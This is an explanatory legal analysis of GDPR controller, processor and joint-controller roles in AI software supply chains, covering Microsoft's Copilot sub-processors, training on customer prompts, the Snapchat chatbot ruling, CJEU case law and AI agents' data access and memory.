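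The chain rarely ends with the model provider, which may rent servers from a cloud company and use another firm to filter prompts. In October 2024, at the request of the Danish data protection authority, the EDPB adopted *Opinion 22/2024* on how much a controller has to know about such chains. The EDPB expects the controller to have the name, address and contact person of every processor and sub-processor readily available at all times, however low the risk. The processor should provide this information without being asked and keep it up to date. This matters partly because a baker who asks the practice for a copy of her data may also ask who has received it.

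Article 28(1) allows a controller to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees that they will protect the data, so a list of names is not enough. The EDPB applies this to the whole chain of processors. The maker should propose only suitable sub-processors, but the practice remains responsible for the decision to use them. How much the practice has to check depends on the risk. It may rely on what the maker tells it, but must ask further questions if the information seems incomplete or wrong. An assistant that drafts reminders about unpaid invoices needs less checking than one that reads payroll files containing sick leave records.

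The EDPB does not expect the practice to collect every contract in the chain. The practice may ask for a copy of a sub-processor's contract, and should decide case by case whether it needs one to show that it has complied with the law. A sub-processor that sends data outside the EU should document the transfer, including where the data are going and the legal ground for sending them. The practice should assess those documents and be able to show them to its data protection authority. This is hard for twelve accountants with little influence over their suppliers, and they can do it only if the maker supplies most of the answers.

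### Microsoft, Anthropic and Copilot

Microsoft's Copilot is an assistant built into the online office programs where customers already keep their email and documents. Some of its answers come from Claude, a family of AI models made by Anthropic. At first, customers who wanted Claude had to turn it on and accept Anthropic's commercial terms and data processing agreement. Microsoft told them they were choosing to share their data with Anthropic, outside the environments Microsoft manages.

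On 7 January 2026, Anthropic became a Microsoft sub-processor. Microsoft then applied its own data protection agreement to Claude and turned the models on by default for most commercial customers. It left them off in the EU, the UK and the European Free Trade Association countries (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland). European customers who had already accepted Anthropic's terms had to opt in again. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft to Enable Anthropic Models by Default* (2025) describes the second opt-in as reasonable because the data protection arrangements changed.

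In Europe, both the default setting and the treatment of data location were different. Microsoft promises its EU and EFTA customers that it will store and process their data within those countries, an area it calls the EU Data Boundary. Lamanna (2026), in *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary*, says this commitment goes beyond what the law requires. Claude was outside the boundary. According to the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026), data sent to Claude went to Anthropic's servers in Amazon or Google data centres, most of them in the United States. The GDPR allows such transfers under certain conditions, for example if the parties sign standard contractual clauses that the European Commission has approved. The customer's instructions must also cover the transfer, and an administrator who deliberately turned Claude on had given a fairly clear instruction.

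| Arrangement | Default in the EU and EFTA | Where the processing takes place | Whose data protection agreement applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude before January 2026 | Off | Outside Microsoft's environments | Anthropic's |
| General Claude setting from 7 January 2026 | Off | Outside the EU Data Boundary | Microsoft's |
| Separate setting for Excel and PowerPoint, spring 2026 | On for accounts created after 25 March; older accounts varied | Outside the EU Data Boundary | Microsoft's |
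| General Claude setting from 9 December 2026 | On, unless an administrator has disabled it | Moving inside the EU Data Boundary | Microsoft's |
| Claude models with data retention | Off | Anthropic stores the data | Not Microsoft's |

The separate setting for Excel and PowerPoint is the hardest to defend. Microsoft turned it on by default for new European accounts even though the data would leave the boundary. For customers who kept the default, that processing was to begin on 4 May, according to a copy of Microsoft's notice in itelio's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default*. An administrator who saw that the general Claude setting was off could have wrongly concluded that Anthropic received nothing. Microsoft encouraged all administrators to check the new setting, but for a customer that never did, the instruction to send data out of the EU could only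 have come from the contract.

In November 2026, Lamanna announced that Claude's processing for EU and EFTA customers would move inside the EU Data Boundary by the end of the year, but he still described the general setting as off by default for them. Nine days later, Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026) reported that Microsoft would turn the setting on from 9 December for every EU and EFTA customer that had not made a selection. erik365.blog's *Microsoft Claude Models Move to EU Data Boundary in 2026* (2026) gives the same date, and Constantin's *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December* (2026) gives it for the UK. Microsoft will keep the models off for customers that have already disabled them, and administrators can still disable them afterwards.

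Under the December change, Microsoft will turn the setting on for customers who have made no selection. That apparently includes an administrator who looked at the setting in the spring, found it off and was content to leave it off. The change does not add a sub-processor. Anthropic has been one since January, and customers have had most of a year to object.

If a customer already uses Copilot, Microsoft has a good argument that the customer's instructions cover the change. The assistant, its tasks and the agreement are unchanged, and the data will stay in the same region once the move is complete. The argument is weaker if the customer left Claude off because it did not want Anthropic to receive its data. That customer thought it had already decided who receives the data, which is an essential choice.

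Two Claude models in the same Microsoft assistant can require different contracts. Anthropic requires data retention for some of its most advanced models, such as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and stores the customer's data itself. In documentation quoted by Topedia Blog, Microsoft warns that its customer agreement, including the data protection terms, does not apply to those data. This avoids the mismatch that Article 28(4) forbids, because Microsoft does not present Anthropic as a sub-processor on terms that Anthropic does not follow. But the customer then has to rely on its own arrangements with Anthropic.

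Microsoft used to promise six months' notice of any new sub-processor that would handle customer data. An agreement dated 22 May 2026, quoted in PPC Land's *Microsoft's DPA update cuts AI subprocessor notice to 30 days* (2026), cuts this to 30 days for sub-processors that support AI functions. Customers have the option to disable the new sub-processor until at least six months after the notice. PPC Land concludes that the option then expires, but the words "at least" leave the end date open. Microsoft has since published a November 2026 edition of the agreement, so the wording may have changed.

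Model providers release new models every few months, and many customers want them quickly, which favors a shorter notice period. But customers also need time to assess a new company. According to PPC Land, the data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse had earlier counted insufficient notice of new sub-processors among seven defects in Microsoft's agreements. A customer that rejects a new sub-processor may cancel without penalty, but if the product is part of a suite, it has to cancel the whole suite and could lose its email because it objected to one model provider. Being able to disable the provider is therefore far more useful to most customers than the right to cancel.

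In July 2026, Microsoft added OpenAI as another AI sub-processor. Until then, Microsoft had run OpenAI's models itself in its own cloud. Microsoft's *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* (2026) told administrators on 9 July that the new setting would turn on automatically for eligible customers on 24 July unless they opted out, which gave them 15 days to act. Microsoft could still have kept its promise of 30 days' notice if it added OpenAI to its public list of sub-processors earlier. Customers can subscribe to changes in that list, but a customer that relies only on messages about settings could miss most of the notice period.

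### How many software makers name their AI sub-processors

Microsoft's customers can look up which AI companies act as sub-processors. DataGrail, a San Francisco company that sells privacy software, examined whether 2,400 popular business software providers disclose the same information. Of the providers that prominently advertise AI, 63.6% did not disclose a third-party AI sub-processor in their legal documents, VentureBeat (2026) reported. VentureBeat does not say how many of the 2,400 providers prominently advertise AI.

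DataGrail's researchers compared each provider's data processing agreement with its product documentation, marketing material, code on GitHub and connections to other companies' systems. Daniel Barber, the company's chief executive, said some agreements named one AI company while the product documentation pointed to three others.

Some of these providers may have no AI sub-processor to disclose because they run their own models. Barber told VentureBeat that he was "very confident" that the gaps were real, because his team had looked at how the products work. But he did not say how many providers run a model on their own servers, whether they built or downloaded it. A provider may also use a model that its cloud company runs, and the list may already include that company as a host. Before July 2026, Microsoft offered OpenAI's models in Copilot without sending prompts to OpenAI.

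The figure may also understate incomplete disclosure. Barber gave the example of a recruiting tool whose agreement names only Claude, although the tool also sends applicants' data to models from OpenAI and Google. Because the agreement names one AI company, the tool apparently would not count among the 63.6%, even though its list is incomplete.

DataGrail sells software that automates supplier assessments, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results. Barber conceded that scepticism was fair, but pointed out that his company does not sell a service for keeping data processing agreements up to date. The comparison with product documentation makes the study more useful than a count of contracts. But the study does not break down who runs the models, so it cannot show that 63.6% of these providers are hiding a sub-processor. If the accounting practice finds no AI company on the maker's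 list, it still has to ask who runs the model.

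## When the software maker becomes a controller, alone or with its customer

A customer that knows which companies receive its data still has to find out what they use it for. When the maker of the bookkeeping program sends the bakery's payroll to a model to answer the bookkeeper's question, the maker acts for the bookkeeper's practice. If the maker also trains a model on that payroll and sells the result to thousands of other practices, it pursues its own purpose, which a processor may not do.

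Under Article 28(10) of the GDPR, a processor that breaks the law by determining the purposes and means of processing "shall be considered to be a controller in respect of that processing". The software maker therefore becomes a controller only for the processing in question, which here is the training. The article leaves the rules on damages, fines and penalties in place, so the maker cannot escape liability for ignoring its customer's instructions by arguing that it was really a controller.

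A maker that thought it was a processor has usually not prepared for a controller's duties, so one decision to reuse the prompts for training can break several articles of the GDPR. The maker has no legal basis on record for the training. It has told the bakers nothing, and they cannot ask a company they have never heard of for a copy of their data.

A maker can also become a controller by arranging in advance with the practice to receive certain data for its own use. Article 28(10) does not apply in that case, because the maker has not gone beyond its instructions. The maker is still a controller under the ordinary definition in Article 4(7), with the same duties.

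### Training on customers' prompts

The argument that training makes the maker a controller has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Whoever decides why and how to process personal data is a controller for that processing.
2. A maker that trains a general model on its customers' prompts does so to get a better product to sell.
3. The maker chose that aim, and it also chose the data and the method.
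4. The maker is therefore a controller for the training.

The definition of a controller is settled law, and a maker can hardly deny that it chose to train the model if its customers first learned of the training from terms it wrote. Makers that deny being controllers usually dispute the claim that training serves their own purposes. They say that improvement is part of the service, because the practice wants an assistant that gets better, will use the improved model itself, and would complain if the assistant made the same mistake about sick pay every year.

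The Software Alliance, an industry group, made a similar argument about California's privacy law. According to JD Supra, the group wanted suppliers to be free to combine data from several businesses when they need to, for example to improve an algorithm that serves all of them. California's rules leave suppliers some room to improve their services, but the GDPR has no such exception.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection authority, heard the same argument in a consultation on generative AI. UK law defines controller and processor the same way the GDPR does. In December 2024, the ICO answered in *Allocating controllership across the generative AI supply chain* that a developer that uses a customer's data to improve its own models is a controller for that processing, even if customers also benefit.

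The ICO has the better argument, because a benefit to the customer does not show who made the decision. Suppose the practice cancels its subscription the day after the maker has trained on its prompts. The practice gains nothing from the training, but the maker still has an improved model to sell to everyone else, so it is hard to describe the training as work done on the practice's behalf. The maker could delete the stored prompts when the service ends, as a processor must, but it might be unable to remove a baker's wage from a model that had memorised it.

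The best argument for the other side comes from spam filters, which work because they learn from many customers' mail. Anyone who buys one is arguably buying that shared learning. A bookkeeping assistant could learn in a similar way which account a flour supplier's invoices belong to. The maker could describe this in the contract, let each customer decline, and collect only the supplier's name and the account. If the supplier is a limited company, none of this may be personal data. If the data is personal, the maker is probably still a controller for the shared model, since no single customer decides what goes into it, who uses it or how long it is kept. But the maker could find a legal basis much more easily than if it trained on payroll data.

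A maker can also improve the assistant for one customer without pursuing a purpose of its own. For example, it might store the practice's corrections in a file that only the practice's assistant reads.

### Fine-tuning for one customer or for many

The Swedish guidance for Eggsplain, the company with the app store, applies the same distinction to fine-tuning. In one of IMY's scenarios, a supplier fine-tunes another company's model on its own initiative, to offer the result to many customers. The supplier chooses the data, decides how to adapt the model and makes the result part of its product. If the data include personal data, the supplier is normally a controller.

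A supplier that fine-tunes a model for a particular customer is normally a processor when the customer states the purpose, selects or supplies the training data, says what the model should be good at, and sets the limits for training and testing. The supplier may still choose the tools, the working method and some technical settings, because those are non-essential means.

A supplier and customer that develop an application together are joint controllers if both influence the purpose and essential means of processing the data, for instance by agreeing which data to use and what to do with the result. A shared commercial interest alone does not make them joint controllers.

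A project can move from one of these arrangements to another. Suppose the practice gives the maker five years of letters to clients and asks for an assistant that writes in the same style. At this stage, the maker is a processor. A year later, the maker wants to offer the model to other practices. IMY requires a separate assessment of that use. If the practice and the maker decide on it together, they may be joint controllers. If the maker decides alone, it is a controller. The maker would also have to consider whether the model might reveal information about one of the practice's clients to a stranger, because IMY warns that a fine-tuned model can produce information connected with its training data.

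The ICO considered a similar case in its *Generative AI fifth call for evidence*, opened in August 2024. A customer sends data to a company to create a special version of the company's general model. The company is most likely a processor if it acts on the customer's behalf and the customer can verify that it complies with the law. If the customer has no meaningful influence over the main decisions in the fine-tuning, the two may be joint controllers. Either way, the company may not simply use what people type into the special version to train its general model, because the ICO treats this later training as a different purpose, outside the customer's original instructions. A company that was the customer's processor can do this training only if the customer agrees to transfer the data to it as a separate controller.

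IMY and the ICO might classify the maker differently in the case of the practice's letters. The practice chose the purpose and the letters but doesn't know how fine-tuning works. In IMY's view, the maker can use its expertise and remain a processor. Under the ICO's approach, the practice's lack of influence could make the maker a joint controller. IMY's view fits the EDPB's guidelines better, because they allow a processor to choose the technical means, and customers often hire processors because they lack the expertise.

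### Why the customer needs a legal basis too

If the maker is a controller for the training, the practice is disclosing personal data to another controller rather than just using a processor. That disclosure is itself processing and needs a legal basis. The practice and the maker each need their own legal basis, because neither can rely on the other's.

The practice would struggle to find a lawful basis for letting the software maker train its model on a payroll. No law requires the practice to help train a bookkeeping model, and it has no contract with the bakers. It could ask for their consent, but they might not feel free to refuse if the request came through their employer. That leaves legitimate interests, which could be the practice's interest in a more accurate assistant or the maker's interest in a better product. The practice would then have to explain why the maker could not train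 on invented payrolls, and why people who gave their bank details to a bakery should expect a software company to train a model on them.

The practice also collected the data to pay wages, which has little in common with training a commercial model. Unless the people concerned consent or a law allows the new use, Article 6(4) of the GDPR requires the practice to assess whether the new purpose is compatible with the original one, taking into account the link between the two, the kind of data and the consequences for people. The new purpose might be compatible for data that say less about people, such as the job titles in a list of business contacts.

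When the practice is only a client's processor, as when it runs payroll strictly on the client's instructions, only the client can decide to give the data away. An employee who clicks "agree" on new terms could therefore make promises to the software maker that the practice has no right to make.

The Swedish law firm Fylgia warns in *Who is responsible for personal data when an AI model is fine-tuned?* (2026) that a standard data processing agreement describing the supplier as a processor for everything may not be enough if the supplier also trains on customer data. Mislabelling the supplier's role in the agreement does not make the training lawful. The parties need a separate arrangement for the training, or a clause that prohibits it.

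### Using a model that somebody trained unlawfully

A company that trains a model unlawfully can also create problems for companies that use it later. The EDPB addressed this in its *Opinion 28/2024*, adopted in December 2024 at the request of the Irish data protection authority. Whether those problems arise depends largely on whether the finished model still contains personal data. The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if people are very unlikely to obtain personal data from it, either deliberately or by asking ordinary questions.

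If the model contains personal data and the company that trained it also uses it, authorities have to decide case by case whether the unlawful training makes the later use unlawful. If another company uses the model, that company should assess whether the developer trained it unlawfully, considering, for example, where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. The greater the risk to people, the more thorough the assessment should be. If the model is truly anonymous, the unlawful training does not make its later use unlawful, but whoever uses the model still has to comply with the GDPR for any personal data they put into it.

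A developer that trained a model on data it had no right to use may therefore be able to make the model anonymous and continue to sell it, but it would still be liable for the training. Authorities can fine the developer and order it to erase the unlawfully processed data and, according to the EDPB, even the model itself. A customer that relies on the model could then lose it through no fault of its own.

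The accounting practice can do little to investigate how a large model provider collected its training data years ago. It has less of an excuse if the maker trained the model on the practice's own prompts and disclosed this in the terms, because the practice then knows where some of the data came from and whether it had a legal basis for sharing it.

### Abuse monitoring, ratings, statistics and legal duties

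Training a general model is a fairly clear case. Companies also reuse prompts for purposes that are harder to assign to one side.

Many model providers scan prompts for signs of misuse, such as attempts to write malicious software. Some of this scanning protects the customer. A processor has its own duty to keep data secure, and a customer would want its provider to look for signs that an intruder has taken over its account. But a provider that enforces its own usage rules, or wants to prevent harm to the public, is pursuing its own purpose, however worthwhile. It can argue that the customer bought a service that includes monitoring, just as a storage customer accepts the provider's security measures. That argument is persuasive for an automatic check that the customer has approved, with a fixed date for deletion. It is much weaker if the provider's staff read suspicious prompts and keep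 them for years to train better detectors. The provider is then probably a controller for those prompts, although it may well have a legitimate interest in keeping some of them.

**User ratings.** A thumbs-down button below an answer often sends the maker the whole conversation along with the rating. If the maker uses the conversation to find out why the practice got a wrong answer, it is acting as a processor. If it collects ratings from all customers to decide what to improve next, it is normally a controller, like IMY's supplier that analyses old support tickets. The bookkeeper's click does not change this. She was complaining about an answer, and she cannot consent for the bakers or, in most offices, decide to give away a client's payroll data. A maker could have the button send only the rating by default and ask separately before attaching the conversation.

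**Statistics from anonymised prompts.** A maker may want to know what share of questions concern wages. The GDPR does not apply to truly anonymous figures, but it does apply to producing them, because the prompts contain personal data. If the maker decides to anonymise the prompts to plan its product, it is a controller for the anonymisation and needs a legal basis. This should be easier to find than one for training, because the intrusion is brief and the result contains no information about any individual. If the customer orders the statistics for its own use, the maker produces them as a processor. Makers sometimes write into their contracts that the customer instructs them to anonymise its data for the maker's benefit. Such a clause shows that the customer knew about the anonymisation, but the purpose is still the maker's.

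If EU or national law requires a processor to go beyond the controller's instructions, the processor must tell the controller first, unless the law forbids that. When the law imposes a task on the software maker itself, the maker generally performs it as a controller, and the legal obligation is its legal basis for processing the data. For example, once the EU AI Act's rules on high-risk AI systems apply, providers must monitor how those systems perform after sale. A program that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but an ordinary bookkeeping assistant probably is not. If error rates and customer reports are enough for this monitoring, the law does not require the maker to collect applicants' CVs, and the maker would need another legal basis to do so.

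### Advertising in a chatbot

A company that uses people's questions to choose advertisements is clearly pursuing its own purpose. A German court recently examined such a case, and its reasoning also affects training.

Snapchat, a messaging app for people aged 13 and over, has a built-in chatbot called My AI. Before people first use the chatbot, the app shows a notice that My AI may use what they share to improve Snap's products and personalise their experience, including ads. They have to tap "Okay" to continue. The Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv) sued Snap Group Limited, the London company that has the contract with German users. In the federation's view, the chatbot deliberately encourages people to share personal data (Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, *Snapchat darf KI-Chatdaten nicht einfach für Werbung nutzen*, 2026). On 17 September 2026, the Cologne Regional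 Court ruled for the federation on every point.

Snap argued that only its American parent company collected the data. The court found that the London company was at least jointly responsible, relying on the company's own terms of service. Pfitzer (2026) explains in *Sensible Daten im KI-Chatbot* that those terms gave the company extensive rights to users' content and the right to show personalised advertising.

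Snap also argued that the ads only matched the context of the conversation and were not personalised. But it had told the court that it used people's requests to My AI to decide whether to show an ad and which one. The court considered this enough to show that Snap processed the requests for advertising.

The most far-reaching part of the ruling concerns sensitive data. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data about health, religion or sexual orientation, among other things, unless a specific exception applies. Snap said it had never asked for such data, and that users who shared it against the company's advice were forcing it on the company. According to de lege data's *LG Köln zu KI-Chatbot* (2026), the court found no support in the wording of Article 9 or in earlier case law for an exception covering data forced on a company. The chatbot invited people to ask all kinds of questions,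 and the advice not to share sensitive information was on a page most of them would never see.

The court followed a 2023 judgment against Meta by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). If a company collects sensitive and other data together and cannot separate them, the prohibition covers the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive. The company then cannot rely on legitimate interests. Tapping "Okay" was not valid consent. Snap could not have relied on legitimate interests even for ordinary data, because when it collected the data it had not told users what those interests were.

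The ruling comes from a court of first instance and concerns a social network with many young users, but Pfitzer thinks the reasoning applies to customer service bots and other chatbots that let people write freely. It should also concern a maker that wants to train on bookkeeping prompts, because payroll files often record sick leave, which is health data. If the maker cannot filter this out, it would need explicit consent or another exception in Article 9 for the whole collection, and its interest in a better product would not be enough. An "Okay" from the bookkeeper would be even weaker consent than one from a Snapchat user, because the bookkeeper enters other people's data while the Snapchat user shared his own.

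### What Zoom and Slack told their customers

Many customers first learn about a new use of their data from the terms of service. In August 2023, users of the video meeting service Zoom noticed that its terms gave the company a broad licence to use what they said, showed and wrote in meetings for purposes including "machine learning, artificial intelligence, training, testing" and improving Zoom's other products. After protests, Zoom added a promise not to train AI models on audio, video or chat without the customer's consent. A few days later, it removed the exception for consent and stated that it did not use such content to train its own or other companies' AI models.

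The promise about consent would have solved little, because the customer was usually the organisation that held the account, and it could not consent for everyone who joined its meetings. A job applicant invited to a video interview does not consent to anything by attending, and can hardly object to the company's settings. Zoom's final wording avoided the problem, because a company that does not train on the content needs no legal basis for training.

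Slack, a workplace messaging service, had a similar dispute in May 2024. Its privacy principles said that its systems analysed customers' messages, content and files to develop AI and machine learning models. To opt out, an organisation had to have an administrator email Slack. Slack said that it used the data for features such as search results and recommendations of channels and emoji, and did not train generative models on them. It then rewrote the principles to make this clearer.

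Slack addressed the fear that its assistant might repeat private messages to strangers, but did not settle whether it was acting as a controller or a processor. A model that recommends emoji to all customers is still a general model, and improving Slack's product is still Slack's own purpose. The limited data and the low risk of disclosure matter mainly for the legal basis. An organisation also does not give its processor a documented instruction to train a model by failing to send an opt-out email.

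### Joint control in three court rulings

The maker and the customer can also be joint controllers. In three judgments, the CJEU found that even companies with quite limited influence could have that role.

Fashion ID, a German online clothes shop, put Facebook's "Like" button on its website. The button sent visitors' data to Facebook whether or not they clicked on it or had an account. In its *Judgment in Case C-40/17* (2019), the CJEU held that the shop could be a joint controller with Facebook for collecting and sending the data, but not for what Facebook did with the data afterwards. The shop had apparently accepted the transfer because the button gave its products more publicity. It had to inform visitors about the collection and transfer, and if the two companies relied on legitimate interests as their legal basis, each needed its own. The case concerned the 1995 directive, but the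 GDPR uses essentially the same definition of a controller.

IAB Europe, a trade association for online advertising, wrote rules for how its members record, store and share people's choices about consent to advertising, but it had no direct access to the data. In *IAB Europe v Gegevensbeschermingsautoriteit* (2024), the CJEU held that such an association is nonetheless a joint controller if it influences the processing for its own purposes and thereby determines the purposes and means together with its members. That does not automatically make it responsible for the targeted advertising that follows.

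Under the ruling, a maker whose program sends prompts directly to a model provider under the customer's own account cannot rely only on never seeing the data. It has no role because it also has no purpose of its own. If it required every customer's assistant to keep detailed records in a set format so that it could later sell services based on them, it could be a joint controller even without receiving any prompts.

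In the third case, an unknown person posted a false advertisement in 2018 on Russmedia's Romanian online marketplace. It offered a woman's sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her request, but other websites had already copied it. In its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), the CJEU held that the marketplace operator was a controller for the personal data in the advertisement, although a user had written and placed it. The operator must identify advertisements with sensitive data before publishing them and check whether the advertiser is the person concerned or has that person's explicit consent.

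Woods (2025) notes in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity* that Russmedia's terms of use allowed the company to use, distribute, modify and translate users' content and transfer it to partners. The CJEU took this as a sign that Russmedia published the data for purposes that "go beyond the mere provision of a service" to the advertiser. The court also noted that Russmedia set the parameters for how advertisements reached the public.

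Many software makers have equally broad licences, often because a lawyer wanted to cover every possibility. Zoom's 2023 licence was at least as broad. But it is uncertain how far the ruling extends. Woods notes that the CJEU did not say how many of these features a service must have to be a controller. The commentary on LexBlog stresses the particular facts, including the few constraints on anonymous advertisers who posted harmful content. An assistant that answers a bookkeeper's question publishes nothing, so a broad licence alone should not make its maker a controller for the answer. The licence is still evidence against the maker, as it was against Snap in Cologne. A maker that doesn't plan to use these rights therefore has good reason to delete them.

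### Whether switching on a feature is a joint decision

Suppose the maker offers an assistant that also uses prompts for training, and the customer can only switch the whole feature on or off. The maker wrote the program, chose the model and decided to train on the prompts. It is debatable whether a customer that switches the assistant on has decided anything together with the maker.

Fashion ID suggests that it has. The shop did not design the "Like" button and could not change what it sent to Facebook. According to 5RB's *Fashion ID GmbH & Co KG v Verbraucherzentrale NRW eV*, the shop still had "decisive influence" because it knew that the button collected personal data, and the collection could not have happened unless it installed the button. The practice similarly makes the collection of the bakers' data possible. The EDPB also accepts that joint control can result from converging decisions,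 which two parties make separately but which complement each other. A customer with few options is still responsible for its choice, as the German digital industry association Bitkom argued in *EDPB Guidelines on the Concepts of Controller & Processor in the GDPR*, using the example of a business that adopts an email service it can barely customise.

The argument against joint control is that the practice decided to get help with its bookkeeping, and the maker separately decided to train a model. The practice has no say in which prompts the maker selects, what it trains or who buys the result, and may not want the training at all. If accepting a supplier's fixed terms were enough for joint control, almost every customer of an online service would be a joint controller with its supplier, and few suppliers would be processors. IMY likewise says that using the same technical infrastructure or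 having a common economic interest is normally not enough.

The two answers partly concern different operations. When the assistant answers a question, the practice is the controller and the maker is its processor, even if the design is fixed. The maker alone is the controller for the training, just as Facebook was for its later use of the data. The dispute is about the step in between, when prompts leave the practice's control and become available for training.

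For that step, the practice's knowledge and reasons matter most. If the maker offers a lower price to customers who allow training, and the practice accepts, the case is close to Fashion ID. Both companies gain from the transfer, so they are probably joint controllers for it. If the practice knows about the training and accepts it only because it wants the assistant, its role is less certain. It could be a joint controller or a separate controller that discloses data to another controller, which is how the ICO describes a transfer for later training. In both cases, the practice needs a legal basis and must inform the people concerned. Joint control would also require an arrangement with the maker under Article 26.

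A practice that accepts terms it finds unacceptable cannot excuse itself by saying that the maker refused to negotiate. The law firm Elvinger Hoss notes in *EDPB Guidelines 07/2020* that unequal bargaining power does not justify accepting terms that violate the GDPR. But if the maker starts training without telling anyone, the practice has not decided anything, so the maker is the sole controller under Article 28(10). The practice may still have to explain why it chose the maker as its processor and how it supervised the maker's work.

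### Whether the maker also helps to decide about the answers

The ICO goes further and suggests that a model developer and its customer may often be joint controllers even when the model only answers the customer's questions. It is referring to "closed-access" models, which customers can use but cannot inspect or fundamentally change. The developer chooses the training data, architecture and safeguards before any customer uses the model, and these choices partly determine how the model will handle the customer's data. A customer that cannot understand or change those choices may lack real control over the processing.

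Five of the seven organisations that answered the ICO's survey agreed with its initial analysis, but technology companies and trade bodies mostly did not. Developers accepted that they were controllers for developing their models, but argued that they had too little influence over how customers used the models to be controllers for that use. CIPL (2024), a privacy policy think tank, cautioned against presuming joint control for closed models before looking at the particular case. In *Do you agree with the analysis presented in the call for evidence?*, the law firm Cripps doubted that customers with little understanding of a model could workably divide responsibilities for it.

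In its December 2024 response, the ICO kept its position but also stressed what the customer knows and how much control the developer gives it. Those are a better test than whether the model is closed. The developer's choice of architecture affects the quality of every answer, but it does not determine whose wages the practice looks up, how long anyone keeps the prompt or who receives it. Those decisions are the essential means, and if the practice makes them from a full description, the developer can be a processor. But if the developer decides how long to keep prompts and will not say who reads them, the ICO is right to suspect that it is a controller.

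One trade body warned the ICO that the stronger party could use joint control to push its duties onto the weaker one, although a small customer might expect the arrangement to make a powerful supplier share the responsibility. The ICO replied that joint controllers do not have to share every duty equally. But the practice would still be negotiating with a company that writes the same terms for all its customers, and a baker could still claim full compensation from the practice alone for damage that both controllers were responsible for.

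## Agents that choose which data to use and where to send them

When the bookkeeper asks the assistant why the bakery's wage bill rose, she has already settled whose data it needs. She leaves much more open when an accountant falls ill and she asks an agent to move all of Thursday's client meetings to the following week. She has set the goal, but the agent decides as it works which emails to read, what to tell each client and which outside services to use. If nobody at the practice chose those steps, the practice may not be the controller for all of them, and the company behind the agent may be more than a processor.

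### Accounts, outside services, memory and unapproved steps

An agent usually runs on the same kind of language model as an assistant. According to Nannini and colleagues, it differs in that it breaks a goal into smaller tasks, calls outside tools, carries out intermediate steps without asking for approval each time, changes things in the outside world, and adjusts its plan based on the results.

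To do this, an agent needs access to several accounts at once. The assistant in the bookkeeping program could read only the client files, but an agent that moves meetings also needs the calendar and the mailbox. It may log in as the employee or through a technical account. Some agents control the cursor and read the screen, and the AEPD points out that this lets them do whatever the employee can do. A mailbox also holds far more than any one task needs, so a search for the bakery's messages about Thursday may turn up a baker's sick note.

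Each call to an outside service can carry personal data out of the practice long before the agent produces a result. The AEPD warns that the employee and the controller may both fail to notice these calls. An agent could accept a website's terms or give consent just to read a page, and so bind the practice to a company nobody there has heard of.

An agent's memory can last much longer than a task. Short-term memory covers the current task, while long-term memory, according to the AEPD, can hold facts about people, records of past tasks, and rules for doing a task, which some agents revise based on experience. Suppose the agent reads that the bakery's owner cannot meet in the mornings because she has dialysis. To move her meeting, it only needs to know that she is unavailable in the mornings. If it also stores the reason, the practice has health data in a new place, and they could reappear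 in unrelated work.

A practice can reduce this risk by dividing the agent's memory. The options range from a single store, from which the agent picks whatever seems relevant, to a separate memory for each purpose, case and user. The AEPD wants memory separated at least by purpose, so that a password an employee supplied for one job is not available in another. It also warns about logs. If the practice uses one agent for payroll, tax and correspondence, the underlying model's logs combine data from all three, often on another company's servers.

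A company that stores an agent's memory for the practice is a processor, like one that stores prompts, unless it uses the data for its own ends. Rules that the agent rewrites are harder to deal with because by June the agent may no longer match the description the practice approved in January, even though nobody has released an update.

The number of steps the agent takes without approval depends on how the practice sets it up. The AEPD describes four levels of autonomy. The agent can propose steps and leave a person to carry them out, work with a person, act alone but consult a person or ask for approval, or act while a person watches. At the lowest level, the bookkeeper gets a list of suggested times and writes to the clients herself, while at the highest she may not learn what the agent wrote until a client replies.

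### The argument that control moves to the provider

Only a controller may decide which data to process, because that decision is one of the essential means of processing. The agent, not the bookkeeper, selected which emails to use at run time. But the agent cannot be a controller, since only a person or an organisation can be one. According to the autonomy argument, the decision must therefore belong to whoever shaped how the agent selects data. That is mainly its provider, which chose or trained the model, wrote its standing instructions and decided how widely it searches. The provider would then be a controller, perhaps jointly with the practice.

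This argument is stronger for agents than for the assistant that attaches two months of payroll to every question about wages. The software maker can describe the assistant's rule in a sentence for the practice to approve, but no provider can tell the practice in advance which emails an agent will open. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the same difficulty with the impact assessments that the GDPR requires before high-risk processing. Because it is hard to specify in advance what personal data an agent will process or for what purposes, these written risk analyses are most effective if organisations keep updating them.

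Fenwick, Jurcys and Minssen, in *When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law* (2026), argue that consent and purpose limitation become "functionally obsolete" when nobody can determine an agent's intent in advance. Purpose limitation is the rule that an organisation must collect personal data for specified purposes and not use them later in incompatible ways. But the rule concerns the organisation's purposes, not the agent's intent. The practice can state precisely that its purpose is to move Thursday's meetings. It would have much more trouble stating its purpose if the bookkeeper had told the agent to "keep clients happy".

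*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes goal autonomy, which only the human user has, from solution autonomy, which the agent has. This roughly matches the GDPR's distinction between purposes and means. The autonomy argument shows at most that the provider influenced the means, but Article 4(7) refers to both purposes and means, and the provider has no interest of its own in whether the bakery's owner comes in on Tuesday or Wednesday.

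### The AEPD's reply

In its February 2026 guide to agents, the AEPD treats an agent as a means of processing, like any other system. The organisation that determines the purposes and means of processing remains the controller when it uses an agent. The AEPD also warns that the mere mention of agents can create a "technological fog".

The AEPD suggests imagining people doing the agent's work. In its example, an agent finds a trip in an employee's calendar, compares hotels, checks exchange rates, transport and the weather, buys the tickets and sends the employee an itinerary. An office assistant could do the same work with the same data, or the employer could hire a travel agency as its processor. The questions about purpose, legal basis and how much data the job requires would be the same in all three cases. A travel agency should offer the same guarantees whether its staff or an AI agent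 does the work.

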